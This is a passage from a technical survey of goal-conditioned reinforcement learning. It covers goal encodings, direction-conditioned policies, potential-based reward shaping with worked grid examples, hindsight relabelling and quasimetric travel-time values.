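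The distances preserve more information about which action to take than the value does, probably because the agent also sees the grid. If the two cubes are at different distances from the agent, the distance to the correct cube identifies it. Once the agent has picked up that cube, however, several destinations may be equally far away in different directions, so the distance may not identify the correct one.

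To test an encoding, the researchers had an agent choose at random among the actions that would be best for the goals consistent with the current z. They ran each of 600 tasks 50 times. The agent succeeded with "signs", although this encoding discards most of the information about value. It often failed with "value only", and it did better with the distances, though they still limited its success. Across 2,000 further encodings generated at random, success followed Δ_A much more closely than Δ_V. Hyeon and colleagues point out that how closely it did so depends on which encodings the generator happened to produce. The four named encodings are therefore clearer evidence, because they show directly that either gap can be almost zero while the other is large.

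### Robot arms that learn from recordings

Hyeon and colleagues propose training the encoding and the controller together to predict the actions in recorded behaviour. If the prediction loss is within ε of the lowest possible loss, Δ_A is at most ε. This follows from the earlier result, because the excess loss is the modelling error plus Δ_A, and neither can be negative. The proof assumes that the recordings show the best actions. In practice they don't, so the training gives more weight to actions that led to progress.

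The researchers compared the two encodings on OGBench, a benchmark in which simulated robots learn to reach goals from recordings alone. In the cube tasks, a robot arm must arrange two, three or four cubes. The "play" recordings show efficient behaviour, and the "noisy" ones include random movements. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over eight training runs with different random seeds. GCIQL and GCIVL are standard methods without a separate planner.

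| Task | HIQL, value encoding | HIQL, action encoding | GCIQL | GCIVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cubes, play | 26 | 42 | 69 | 36 |
| Two cubes, noisy | 25 | 29 | 13 | 20 |
| Three cubes, play | 16 | 41 | 30 | 8 |
| Three cubes, noisy | 9 | 19 | 14 | 14 |
| Four cubes, play | 1 | 28 | 1 | 0 |
| Four cubes, noisy | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Scene, play | 56 | 78 | 53 | 54 |

The action encoding did better than the value encoding on every task. But GCIQL did far better than either encoding on the task with two cubes and play recordings, so a hierarchy with a good encoding isn't always the best choice. When the robot had only camera images, the action encoding raised average success over three seeds from 5 to 53 per cent on the cube task and from 23 to 53 per cent on the scene task.

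Even with a more flexible type of policy, the value encoding still succeeded only 1 per cent of the time when there were four cubes. We would expect this if the encoding had lost necessary information, since a better model reduces only the modelling error. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the planner with one that always supplied a correct subgoal. The controller with the value encoding still did much worse on the cube tasks, although the learned values rose along the best routes as they should. Poor planning and an unreliable value function therefore can't fully explain the difference.

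Giving the controller the raw subgoal, with no encoding, also worked less well than the action encoding. With three cubes and play recordings, the success rate was 23 per cent with the raw subgoal, 41 with the action encoding and 16 with the value encoding. A raw subgoal includes many details that don't matter for the next action, and the planner has to predict them all. The action encoding may therefore help partly by making subgoals easier to predict. Δ_A was measured only on the small grid, so we can't tell how large each effect is on the robot tasks.

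### How an agent can recover the action from values

The argument applies to a controller that receives one encoding and must act on it at once. An agent that can calculate V(s, g) for neighbouring states and knows where each step leads can still use the value function to choose actions by comparing those states, as on the line of eleven cells. Hyeon and colleagues identify the best actions on their own grid in this way, as those that lead to a state one step closer to the goal.

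An agent without a model could still use the distance if it remembered its last move. If it steps left and the distance grows from 1 to 2, it can turn round, which wastes two steps. The controllers in these experiments had neither a model nor a memory of their last move.

Another solution is to store *action values*. Q(s, a, g) is the return expected from taking action a first and acting as well as possible afterwards. In cell 3, with cell 4 as the goal and a discount factor of 0.9, it is −1 for stepping right and −2.71 for stepping left. With cell 2 as the goal, the two values are swapped. An encoding that preserves all action values therefore has to distinguish the two goals, and Hyeon and colleagues prove that such an encoding is action-sufficient, provided ties between best actions are broken consistently. In a test with four seeds, an encoding learned from action values matched the action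 encoding at 42 per cent with two cubes, but with three cubes it reached 32 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the action encoding.

Suppose the encoding z depends only on the goal, not on the current state, and yields the correct value from every state. If the value is 0 only at the goal, no two goals can have the same z, because an agent at one of them would calculate a value of 0 for the other as well. So cells 2 and 4 must have different encodings, but z must also keep every other detail that distinguishes two goals, even if the detail is irrelevant to the task.

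### A direction in a space that includes the walls

A bearing fails when it points through a wall. In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues tried taking the bearing in a learned space where places on opposite sides of a wall can be far apart.

They started from contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), in which an agent learns from its own experience which later states tend to follow which actions. CRL learns an encoder ψ for goals and another for pairs of a state and an action, and trains them so that an action's encoding lies close to those of the states it tends to lead to. The policy then learns to choose actions whose encodings lie close to the goal's. In ordinary CRL, the policy receives the goal as raw coordinates. In the new method, DCP, it receives two quantities in the learned space:

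r = |ψ(g) − ψ(s)|

d = (ψ(g) − ψ(s)) / r

Here d is a direction, as in FeUdal Networks, and r is a distance. The encoder ψ uses only the coordinates that define success, such as a ball's position, but the policy also receives the full state, including the robot's posture and speed.

While collecting experience, DCP directs the agent to waypoints on the way to the final goal. It keeps a pool of 512 states that the agent has recently visited. Every 25 steps, it draws 32 of them and chooses as the waypoint the one whose encoding has the largest inner product with the final goal's encoding. After training, the agent no longer needs waypoints, and the policy receives the direction and distance to the final goal.

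DCP therefore changes two things, and the researchers trained agents with every combination of them on nine simulated tasks. The table shows the percentage of test episodes in which the agent reached the goal at least once, averaged over five seeds. The Ant is a four-legged robot, and the Pusher is an arm that pushes a cylinder.

| Task | Coordinates, final goal (CRL) | Coordinates, waypoints | Direction and distance, final goal | Direction and distance, waypoints (DCP) |
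|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze Big | 18.3 | 23.3 | 28.4 | 29.9 |
| AntMaze Hardest | 12.2 | 14.2 | 18.4 | 16.1 |
| Ant U-Maze | 40.8 | 49.8 | 46.2 | 55.0 |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.4 |
| AntPush | 45.6 | 51.4 | 19.5 | 42.7 |
| PusherEasy | 4.4 | 34.1 | 74.2 | 55.4 |
| PusherHard | 28.8 | 27.8 | 69.0 | 47.7 |
| PusherHard Far | 12.5 | 9.0 | 54.1 | 47.4 |
| AntSoccer | 22.6 | 14.1 | 21.4 | 12.9 |

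DCP did better than CRL on seven tasks. CRL was ahead on AntPush, where the results varied widely between seeds, and clearly ahead on AntSoccer. The waypoints seem to explain DCP's lower success on AntSoccer, since success rose to about CRL's level when the policy used direction and distance to the final goal instead. On the Pusher tasks, both versions with direction and distance beat both versions with coordinates. The new inputs make the network slightly larger, but this doesn't explain the gain, since a CRL policy enlarged to the same size succeeded on only 4.7 per cent of PusherEasy episodes.

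Reversing the direction d had a drastic effect, as changing the stored bearing did in the flies. With everything else unchanged, success fell from 45.8 to 0.2 per cent for a wheeled robot in a U-shaped maze, and from 35.9 to 2.9 per cent for a robot in a puck-pushing task.

The distance gives the policy information that the direction leaves out. Suppose the encodings of the current state, a waypoint and the goal are at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. The waypoint and the goal are in the same direction, but the goal is twice as far away. A robot with momentum might need to start braking for the waypoint but not for the goal. Together, d and r give the whole displacement ψ(g) − ψ(s), so DCP's input is a relative position rather than a pure directional goal. Swaminathan and colleagues report no run with the direction alone, so it is unclear how much the distance contributes. In one maze, they replaced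 the final goal with a point halfway along the shortest route, and the policy's action stayed similar, with an average cosine of 0.789. When they used a point off the route at the same distance from the agent, the average cosine was −0.072. The action therefore seems to depend more on where the target lies than on how far away it is, at least in that maze.

The learned space only partly solves the problem of the wall. For some pairs of positions in the U-shaped maze, heading straight for the goal conflicts with the shortest route. Moving to reduce the learned distance agreed with a best first move in 70.9 per cent of these pairs, so it would still start the agent the wrong way in the rest.

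Raw coordinates identify the goal completely, so action-insufficient input can't explain why CRL's policy did worse. DCP's input helps because ψ already encodes something about the routes, which the policy would otherwise have to learn. But this also means ψ can become outdated, like the stored table. If someone moved a wall after training, the direction would still reflect the old maze until the agent had learned the new one.

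## Reward shaping: paying for progress without changing the goal

An agent rewarded only for entering cell 7 has nothing to learn from until it happens to enter that cell. This takes little time on a short line, but it could take very long in a large maze. The designer can help by adding rewards for progress, which researchers call *reward shaping*. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, the idea goes back to Skinner, who in 1938 described building up complex behaviour in animals from simple actions. The agent learns from R + F, where R is the task's own reward and F is the shaping reward, but the designer still judges it by R alone.

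### A bonus for every step closer

Suppose we add a reward of 1 for every step that brings the agent closer to cell 7 and nothing for a step back. Walking straight from cell 3 to cell 7 earns 1, 1, 1 and 2, a return of 4.17. Shuttling between cells 3 and 4 forever earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, a return of 5.26. The best policy, with a return of 6.16, is to walk to cell 6 and then shuttle between cells 5 and 6 forever, so the agent never enters cell 7.

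This happened in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), where an agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. The agent earned reward on every circle because part of each one led towards the goal.

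Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) show in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that, over any closed loop, such a bonus adds up to half the combined size of all the rises and falls in the measure of progress. This total is positive unless the measure stays constant. They trained agents with this kind of bonus in small simulated mazes, and in 20 runs no agent learned the task.

The obvious fix is to give a reward of −1 for every step back. Shuttling between cells 3 and 4 then earns 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, which comes to only 0.53, while walking to the target still earns 4.17. This fix works here, but a later example will show that it can fail in other cases.

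Other ways of rewarding progress have similar problems. *ViStep-RL* (2026), a paper on training visual agents for long tasks, considers rewarding the agent at every step for its total progress so far. Suppose a task lasts ten steps and the final answer counts for a tenth of the progress. An agent that completes everything but the answer in the first step and then waits receives 0.9 ten times, or 9 in total. An agent that progresses evenly and answers in the last step receives 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1 = 5.5.

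Even a bonus that the agent can collect only once may change its behaviour. If the first visit to cell 2 earns 0.2, an agent in cell 3 gets a return of 0.79 by stepping left for the bonus before walking to the target, compared with 0.73 for going directly to the target. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes this point about rewards written by language models. It adds that bonuses given at every step are a more direct problem, because they can favour longer episodes.

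### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that avoids these problems. The designer chooses a *potential function* Φ, which assigns a number to every state, and pays

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a step from s to s′. Their theorem is that a policy is optimal for the task with this reward added if and only if it is optimal for the original task. This holds for any Φ, even a badly chosen one. *Reward Shaping* notes that Porteus had established a similar result in 1975.

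The proof needs only some cancelling. Over an episode, the discounted shaping rewards are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). After T steps, only the two ends remain:

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends and Φ is bounded, γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to 0. If the episode ends, we set the potential of the final state to 0. In both cases the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), and the agent does not control its starting state s₀. This sum is the same for every trajectory from s₀, so shaping changes every policy's average return by the same amount, even when chance plays a part.

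This proves slightly more than the theorem requires, because the whole ranking of policies stays the same, not just which policies are best. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that the argument also covers agents that see only part of their surroundings, because it doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its steps. Their episodes stop after 324 steps even if the agent hasn't finished. When an episode is cut off this way, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) remains, but with a discount factor of 0.99 it is at most about 4 per cent of the largest potential.

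On the line, let Φ(s) be the negative of the distance to cell 7, so cell 3 has a potential of −4. The table compares this with the two bonuses.

| Shaping reward | Walk from 3 to 7 | Shuttle between 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.73 | 0 |
| 1 for a step closer | 4.17 | 5.26 |
| 1 for a step closer, −1 for a step back | 4.17 | 0.53 |
| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 4.73 | 4.00 |

In the last row, both returns are exactly 4 higher than without shaping, so walking to the target is still better by 0.73.

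### What a loop earns

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains the theorem by saying that no cycle of states yields a net benefit from shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects the stronger claim, made by some people, that a cycle earns no shaping reward at all.

The table already contains a counterexample. Stepping from cell 3 to cell 4 pays 0.9 × (−3) + 4 = 1.3, and stepping back pays 0.9 × (−4) + 3 = −0.6. With discounting, the round trip earns 1.3 − 0.54 = 0.76. In general, a loop of L steps that starts and ends in s earns

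(γ^L − 1)Φ(s)

which is positive if Φ(s) is negative, and negative if Φ(s) is positive.

The loop still gives the agent no advantage. In cell 3, the shaping rewards to come are worth 4, whatever the agent does. If it makes a round trip first, it gets 0.76 from the loop, but the two-step delay reduces the value of the remaining 4 to 3.24, so the total is still 4. The loop gives the agent some of the shaping reward earlier than it would otherwise have received it, but delays the task's own reward. The 0.76 could still mislead an agent that considers only the next few rewards.

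### Is this the only safe form?

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other shaping reward may lead to worse policies, though it does not necessarily do so.

Suppose the bonus for a step closer is 0.1 instead of 1. In cell 6, the agent can enter cell 7 for a return of 1.1, or shuttle forever for a return of 0.47. It enters, so this bonus is harmless even though no potential function produces it. Any bonus below about 0.27 is harmless on this line. But if the task reward for entering cell 7 were only 0.3, entering would return 0.4, and the agent would shuttle instead. Only bonuses produced by a potential function are harmless whatever the task rewards are and wherever the steps lead.

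The reasoning behind the converse is short. Suppose a shaping reward adds up to the same total from a given state whatever the agent does, and call this total −Φ(s). After a step to s′ the remaining total is −Φ(s′), discounted once, so

−Φ(s) = F(s, s′) − γΦ(s′)

which is the potential form again. If F doesn't have this form, there must be two courses of action from some state for which it adds up to different totals. We can then invent a task in which these two are equally good and better than everything else. Adding F breaks the tie, so one of them is no longer optimal.

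This argument requires that the agent might be able to choose between the two courses. The original proof allowed for every way in which actions could lead from state to state. The proof in *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) works even if we already know that many steps are impossible, as long as the agent might be able to choose between any two states that could come next. The paper compares potential shaping to gravity, where the energy a hiker needs to gain depends only on the heights at the start and end of the walk, not on the route.

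If we know exactly what every action does, many more changes to the reward are safe. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) characterise all of them in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A new reward R₂ preserves the optimal policies exactly when there is a function Ψ of states such that the expected value of R₂ + γΨ(s′) equals Ψ(s) for the best actions and is less than Ψ(s) for all others. For example, a reward of 0 for a best step and −1 for any other step meets this condition with Ψ equal to 0 everywhere. But we would have to know the best step in every cell beforehand, and write a new reward if someone moved the target.

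### When the potential is the optimal value

Suppose we use the value under the best policy as the potential, so that Φ(s) = 0.9^(d−1) at distance d from cell 7. A step closer, from any cell except cell 6, then pays

0.9 × 0.9^(d−2) − 0.9^(d−1) = 0

The last step gets a reward of 1 from the task and 0 − 1 from shaping, for a total of 0 again. A step back from cell 3 gets 0.9 × 0.656 − 0.729, or about −0.14, and a step back from cell 6 gets −0.19. So the total reward is 0 for every right step and negative for every wrong one.

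The agent can now find the best step from the next reward alone, without waiting for the task's reward, because the value of every state under the new reward is 0. When an action can have several outcomes, the agent compares actions by their average next reward.

Someone who already knew these values would have no need to train the agent, so Klassen concludes that a good potential should approximate them. For example, suppose each move in a grid gives a reward of −1 and succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise takes the agent in a random direction. The agent should then make roughly 0.8 steps of progress per move, so a cell eight steps from the goal gets a potential of −8/0.8 = −10.

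In a second example, the agent has to collect four flags in a fixed order before it goes to the goal. With n flags collected, the potential is

Φ(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5)/5) × t

where t is a rough estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. If t is 20, the potential starts at −18 and rises by 4 with every flag, to −2. The number of flags collected has to be part of the state here, like the memory in a reward machine.

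### A payment with no goal in it

Potential shaping combines all three forms of goal. The task's own reward can come from a predicate, such as "the agent has entered cell 7". The potential is a valuation of states. The shaping term rewards movement, as a directional goal would.

But this shaping reward is not a goal of its own. If we remove the task's reward, and the episode never ends, every policy has a return of −Φ(s₀), so the agent has no reason to prefer walking to the target over shuttling or standing still. If a goal's meaning is a preference over policies, as Abel and Ho propose, the shaping reward alone provides none. It affects how the agent learns, while the task alone determines which policies are best.

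This depends on the factor γ in front of Φ(s′). METRA, the method that rewards a robot for moving along a vector, pays the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and without discounting these differences cancel except at the two ends. If we add them up with discounting, over an episode that never ends, we get

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) × (Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …)

The second part does depend on what the agent does. It is an average of the potentials of all later states, weighted toward the earlier ones. A plain reward for movement therefore includes the goal of reaching states with high potential early and staying there. It has the same effect on the agent's choices as rewarding the agent at every step for the potential of the state it is in.

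This is why penalizing steps back doesn't work in general. That scheme uses minus the distance as the potential and rewards the agent with the plain difference in potential. It works on the line only because the goal built into that potential matches the task. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives cell 0 a potential of 10 and every other cell a potential of 0. Under the plain difference, an agent that steps left three times from cell 3 gets 10 for the third step, which is worth 8.1 after discounting. It can then keep stepping left, which leaves it in cell 0 with no penalty. Walking to the target is worth only 0.73, so the agent stays in cell 0 forever.

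With the factor γ, the agent gets a reward of 9 for arriving in cell 0, which is worth 7.29 after discounting. Each further step in cell 0 gives a reward of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and if the agent stays forever, these penalties also add up to 7.29 after discounting. If it leaves right after arriving, it loses 10, which is again 7.29 after discounting. The agent gains nothing from the detour in either case, and the best policy is still to walk to cell 7.

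Khabibullaev and Dandekar make the difference explicit by splitting the shaping reward into two parts:

F(s, s′) = (Φ(s′) − Φ(s)) + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The first part rewards progress. The second subtracts reward for every step the agent spends in a state with a positive potential and adds reward for every step in a state with a negative one. If the potential is minus the distance to cell 7, an agent that pushes against the left end of the line gets a reward of 0.7 per step without moving.

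### Payments for movement or better first guesses

Many learning programs keep a table with their current estimate of each action value, Q(s, a). In *Q-learning*, the program corrects an entry after every step by a fraction α of the error

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward it has just received and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. The error is positive when the step turned out better than the table predicted.

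Wiewiora compares two such programs. The first starts with 0 in every entry and receives the shaping reward. The second starts with Φ(s) in every entry for state s and receives no shaping reward. He proves that if both have the same experiences, they make the same corrections.

For example, let Φ be minus the distance to cell 7 and α be 0.5, and let both programs step right from cell 3. The first receives a shaping reward of 1.3, and its table contains only zeros, so its error is 1.3 and its entry for this step rises from 0 to 0.65. The second receives no reward, and its table holds −3 for cell 4 and −4 for cell 3. Its error is therefore 0.9 × (−3) − (−4) = 1.3, and its entry rises from −4 to −3.35. The two entries still differ by Φ(3) = −4.

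The proof repeats this argument for every step. As long as the two tables differ by exactly Φ(s), the extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) comes from the reward in one program and from the table in the other. The two errors are therefore equal, so the tables still differ by Φ(s) after the correction.

Within a state, the two programs' entries all differ by the same amount, so the gaps between actions are the same in both tables. If both programs choose actions by these gaps alone, they choose with the same probabilities. Wiewiora notes that the most common methods work this way, including the one that usually takes the action with the highest entry and occasionally a random one. He concludes that when each state has its own table entry, a designer might as well put the potential into the table and leave the reward unchanged.

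The equivalence suggests another way to understand why shaping is safe. The potential acts like a first guess at the return ahead, which the program corrects as it learns. A wrong guess may slow learning but doesn't change the program's goal. Bahrpeyma warns against applying the equivalence to every learning method. It need not hold if the program estimates values with a neural network, where correcting one value also changes others, or if the program's choices depend on the size of the values and not only on the differences between them.

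### What the final state is worth

The proof assumed that the final state of an episode has a potential of 0. To see why this matters, suppose that cell 0 is a trapdoor that ends the episode with no reward of its own, but still has the mistaken potential of 10. An agent that walks left from cell 3 gets a shaping reward of 9 when it falls in, worth 7.29 after discounting. Because the episode is over, the agent never receives the later penalties that would have cancelled this reward. Falling through the trapdoor is therefore much better for the agent than reaching the target. If the trapdoor has a potential of 0, falling in earns nothing.

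Bahrpeyma credits a 2017 paper by Grześ with showing that breaking this rule can change the policy the agent learns. Learned potentials are a particular risk because they aren't guaranteed to be 0 in the final states unless the designer forces them to be.

The rule also explains why adding 1 to every reward changed the best policy on the line. If every cell has a potential of −10, the shaping reward for each step is 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. Adding 1 everywhere is therefore potential shaping that wrongly gives cell 7 a potential of −10 too. If we give cell 7 a potential of 0, the last step has a shaping reward of 10 instead of 1. Walking to the target then earns 10.73 instead of 4.17, while wandering forever still earns 10, which restores the original gap of 0.73.

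Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that when potentials are negative and final states count as 0, every way of ending the episode brings a bonus, including bad ones such as falling into lava in their mazes. Let Φ be minus the distance to cell 7 again, with a potential of 0 for the trapdoor. In cell 1, falling into the trapdoor gives a shaping reward of 6, while stepping right gives only 0.9 × (−5) + 6 = 1.5. Over the whole episode, the shaping rewards come to 6 either way, and the agent that walks to the target gets another 0.59 from the task. The best policy is therefore still to go right, but an untrained agent that has seen only the first reward would prefer the trapdoor.

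Raising all the other potentials by the same amount moves the problem from the trapdoor to the target. If we add 7 to the potential of every cell that doesn't end the episode, falling into the trapdoor from cell 1 gives a reward of −1 instead of 6. But entering the target from cell 6 now gives 1 from the task and −6 from shaping, so the step that completes the task has a total reward of −5.

### Potentials that change during training

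A designer may want to improve the potential while the agent is learning, perhaps because the program's own estimates have become better than the designer's. In 2012 Devlin and Kudenko showed that this is safe if each potential is the one in force when the agent is in that state:

F = γΦ_{t+1}(s′) − Φ_t(s)

Here Φ_t is the potential function at step t. The same Φ_{t+1} applies when the agent enters s′ and when it leaves, so the terms cancel as before and the total is −Φ₀(s₀). The final state again needs a potential of 0, or another fixed value that doesn't depend on the agent's last action.

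Suppose the designer notices the mistake about cell 0 just after the agent has arrived there, and lowers the cell's potential from 10 to 0. The agent has already received a reward of 9. Devlin and Kudenko's formula uses the cell's potential at the time the agent arrived, so the next step gives 0 − 10 = −10, which is discounted to −9 and cancels the earlier reward exactly. If the program used the new potential for both terms, the next step would give 0 and the agent would keep the 9. It could then gain reward by being in a cell whose potential is about to fall.

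Such errors are easy to make when a program stores its steps and learns from them again later, as many do. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two cases. If the program updates the potential of the state it arrived in but keeps the old potential of the state it left, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee no longer holds. If it recalculates both terms for all its stored steps with the current potential, each recalculation is ordinary shaping with a fixed potential. But the rewards then change from one recalculation to the next, and the theorem doesn't establish that learning will converge.

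### Hints about actions

Potentials can also depend on actions. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan proposed this in 2003 as a way of giving the agent advice such as "in cell 3, go right". The shaping reward becomes

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action that the agent takes in s′. The terms cancel once more, but the total is now −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's first action.

This reverses the advice if used carelessly. Let Φ(3, right) be 1 and all other potentials be 0. For an agent in cell 3, the return from stepping right falls from 0.729 to −0.271. The return from stepping left and then walking to the target stays at 0.590, because the later visit to cell 3 adds and then subtracts the same amount. An agent that picks the action with the higher return will therefore go left. To avoid this, it has to add each action's potential back before comparing them, which gives 0.729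 and 0.590 again. The advice then serves as a first guess at an action's value, just as an ordinary potential does for a state.

Researchers have also looked for ways to use any advice, even if it isn't already a potential. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method for converting any Markov reward into a potential that depends on state, action and time. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues showed that the conversion can still change the optimal policy. They proposed letting the agent use the advice at first, then steadily reducing its weight to zero before training ends, so that the agent finally learns from the task's reward alone. This is safe if the agent has enough training time left to correct anything harmful it learned from the advice.

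Forbes and colleagues keep the advice and correct it only where it would change the agent's choice. They observe that the shaping total can differ between actions as long as the best actions remain equally good and all the others remain worse. Their method, ADOPS, adjusts a step's shaping reward just enough to ensure this.

We can apply the ideal version of ADOPS to the bonus of 1 for every step closer to the target. An agent in cell 6 earns 2 by entering cell 7. If it instead steps back to cell 5 and then walks to the target, it earns nothing for the step back and 0.9 × 2.8 = 2.52 for the rest. ADOPS therefore subtracts slightly more than 0.52 from the reward for stepping back, which makes the detour slightly worse than entering. The discounted shaping rewards still add up to almost 1.19 for the detour and 1 for entering, so no potential function of states could have produced them.

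This doesn't contradict the converse theorem, because the size of the penalty depends on the task and the environment, and 0.52 may be too small if either changes. Calculating the penalty also requires the optimal values, which the agent doesn't know while it is learning, so ADOPS uses the agent's current estimates instead. Bahrpeyma notes that the ADOPS guarantee assumes that training converges to stable policies. The guarantee for an ordinary potential doesn't need this assumption, because the terms cancel regardless of what the agent has learned.

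## How the form of the goal affects learning

The shaping theorem is about which policies are best, not how long an agent takes to find one. Learning time depends on how often the agent's experience gives it something to learn from, which can be very rarely when the goal is a bare predicate.

### The wait for the first success

Suppose an agent starts at the left end of a long line and has to reach a cell n steps away. It knows nothing yet, so it tosses a coin for every step, except that from cell 0 it always goes right. Let h_k be the average number of steps it needs to get from cell k to cell k + 1 for the first time. From cell 0 it needs one step, so h₀ = 1. From any other cell, it goes right half the time. Otherwise it goes left, needs h_{k−1} steps to get back to cell k, and then needs another h_k to move on. So

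h_k = 1 + ½(h_{k−1} + h_k)

which simplifies to h_k = h_{k−1} + 2. The averages are therefore 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the first n odd numbers add up to n². A target 7 cells away takes 49 steps on average, and a target 100 cells away takes 10,000. If the agent can also waste steps pushing against the end of the line, as on our line of eleven cells, the average is n(n + 1).

Every step before the last has a reward of 0, so a failed attempt that came within one cell of the target earns the same reward as one that never left the start. Reaching the target can take much longer in environments other than a line. If every wrong step sent the agent back to the start, reaching a target n cells away would require n correct coin tosses in a row, which takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 steps on average. That is 254 steps for a target 7 cells away and over two million for one 20 cells away.

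Even after the first success, the agent has learned little. In Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.5 and all table entries starting at 0, the first arrival in cell 7 raises the entry for stepping right from cell 6 to 0.5 and leaves the rest at 0. If the agent then walked straight from cell 0 to the target in every episode, the reward would reach one more cell each time, and the entry for stepping right from cell 0 would first change in the seventh episode.

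### Hindsight relabelling

An agent that fails to reach its goal still reaches some other state, and it can learn how to get there. Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced this idea, called *hindsight relabelling*, in 2017. It needs a goal-conditioned policy. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) traces policies for reaching arbitrary states back to work by Kaelbling in 1993.

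Suppose the agent starts in cell 3 with the goal of reaching cell 7, visits cells 4, 5, 4, 5 and 6, and runs out of time. All five rewards are 0. The program then stores a second copy of the episode with cell 6 as the goal and recalculates the rewards, so the last step earns 1. The copy is accurate because stepping right from cell 5 leads to cell 6 whatever the agent was trying to do.

The program can do the same with the other cells along the way. Five steps contain 15 pairs of an earlier and a later state, and in 13 of them the agent ended up in a different cell. An agent that has learned to reach cell 6 can get within one step of its original goal.

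Relabelling requires a predicate that the program can evaluate for any goal, such as "s = g" with g as an input. A sensor that detects only arrival in cell 7 wouldn't be enough. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) extends relabelling from single states to sets of states. For instance, a robot that happens to leave a cup on the table has achieved the goal "the cup is on the table" as well as the goal of having every joint in its arm in that exact position.

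Relabelling doesn't make an agent explore. If the agent never leaves the first room, all its relabelled goals are in that room. Relabelling can also mislead the agent when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a button opens a door one time in ten. If the program attaches the goal "the door is open" only to attempts that ended with an open door, the button will seem to the agent to work every time.

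### Values as travel times

When the only reward is 1 for reaching g, the best value of a state reveals how far away g is. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, write this as

V\*(s, g) = γ^d\*(s, g)

where d\*(s, g) is the smallest number of steps from s to g. With a discount factor of 0.9, a value of 0.656 means that the goal is four steps away. (This formula discounts the reward once more than we did on the line of cells.)

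Travel times obey the triangle inequality,

d\*(s, g) ≤ d\*(s, w) + d\*(w, g)

because going through w is one way of getting from s to g. They can be asymmetric, since sliding down a slope may take 2 steps and climbing back 20. Mathematicians call such an asymmetric distance a *quasimetric*. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (2023) proves that quasimetrics are exactly what a program needs here. The best values for reaching all goals always form one when we reverse their sign, and every quasimetric comes from some environment in this way. The best values for a single fixed goal, by contrast, can be any function at all.

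The values of a poor policy need not have this structure. For example, an agent might take 2 steps from s to w and 3 from w to g, but take 10 steps from s to g when g is its goal from the start.

*Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises how the quasimetric method learns travel times. The method keeps the distance across every observed step at or below the cost of that step, and otherwise pushes states as far apart as possible. We can picture the states as beads joined by strings of length 1. If we pull two beads apart until the strings are tight, their distance is the number of strings on the shortest route between them.

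A program can also turn learned travel times into rewards. Bae, Park and Lee (2024), in *TLDR*, trained simulated robots to reach goals with the reward

r = |φ(s) − φ(g)| − |φ(s′) − φ(g)|

which is the reduction in learned distance over one step. This is a plain difference in potential, without the factor γ, but the extra goal it introduces does no harm here because it agrees with the task. In tests with a four-legged robot, on open ground and in a maze, this reward worked better than hindsight relabelling with the bare predicate. It also beat a reward based on the average time the current policy takes, which can be much longer than the shortest time.

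However, the robots learned slowly from camera images, and in a simulated kitchen they rarely reached the goals in the final test. Bae and colleagues also note that their distance is symmetric, like the one in Hilbert representations, so it can't represent the slope correctly.

### Long routes and the state of OGBench

An estimate for a long route depends on estimates for shorter ones, which may still be wrong. Choosing the best of several noisy estimates adds to the error. If two routes both take 10 steps and the program estimates 8 for one and 12 for the other, it will pick the first, and its estimates for longer routes built on that one will also be too low.

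Jeon and Lee reduce both problems by learning short stretches first. Their program repeatedly halves a stretch of recorded behaviour until only single steps remain. It then works back up, multiplying the values of two halves to get the value of the whole (for example, 0.9⁴ × 0.9⁴ = 0.9⁸). It never has to choose between estimates. A route of 3,000 steps needs 12 levels of splitting, whereas updating one step at a time could require a chain of 3,000 updates.

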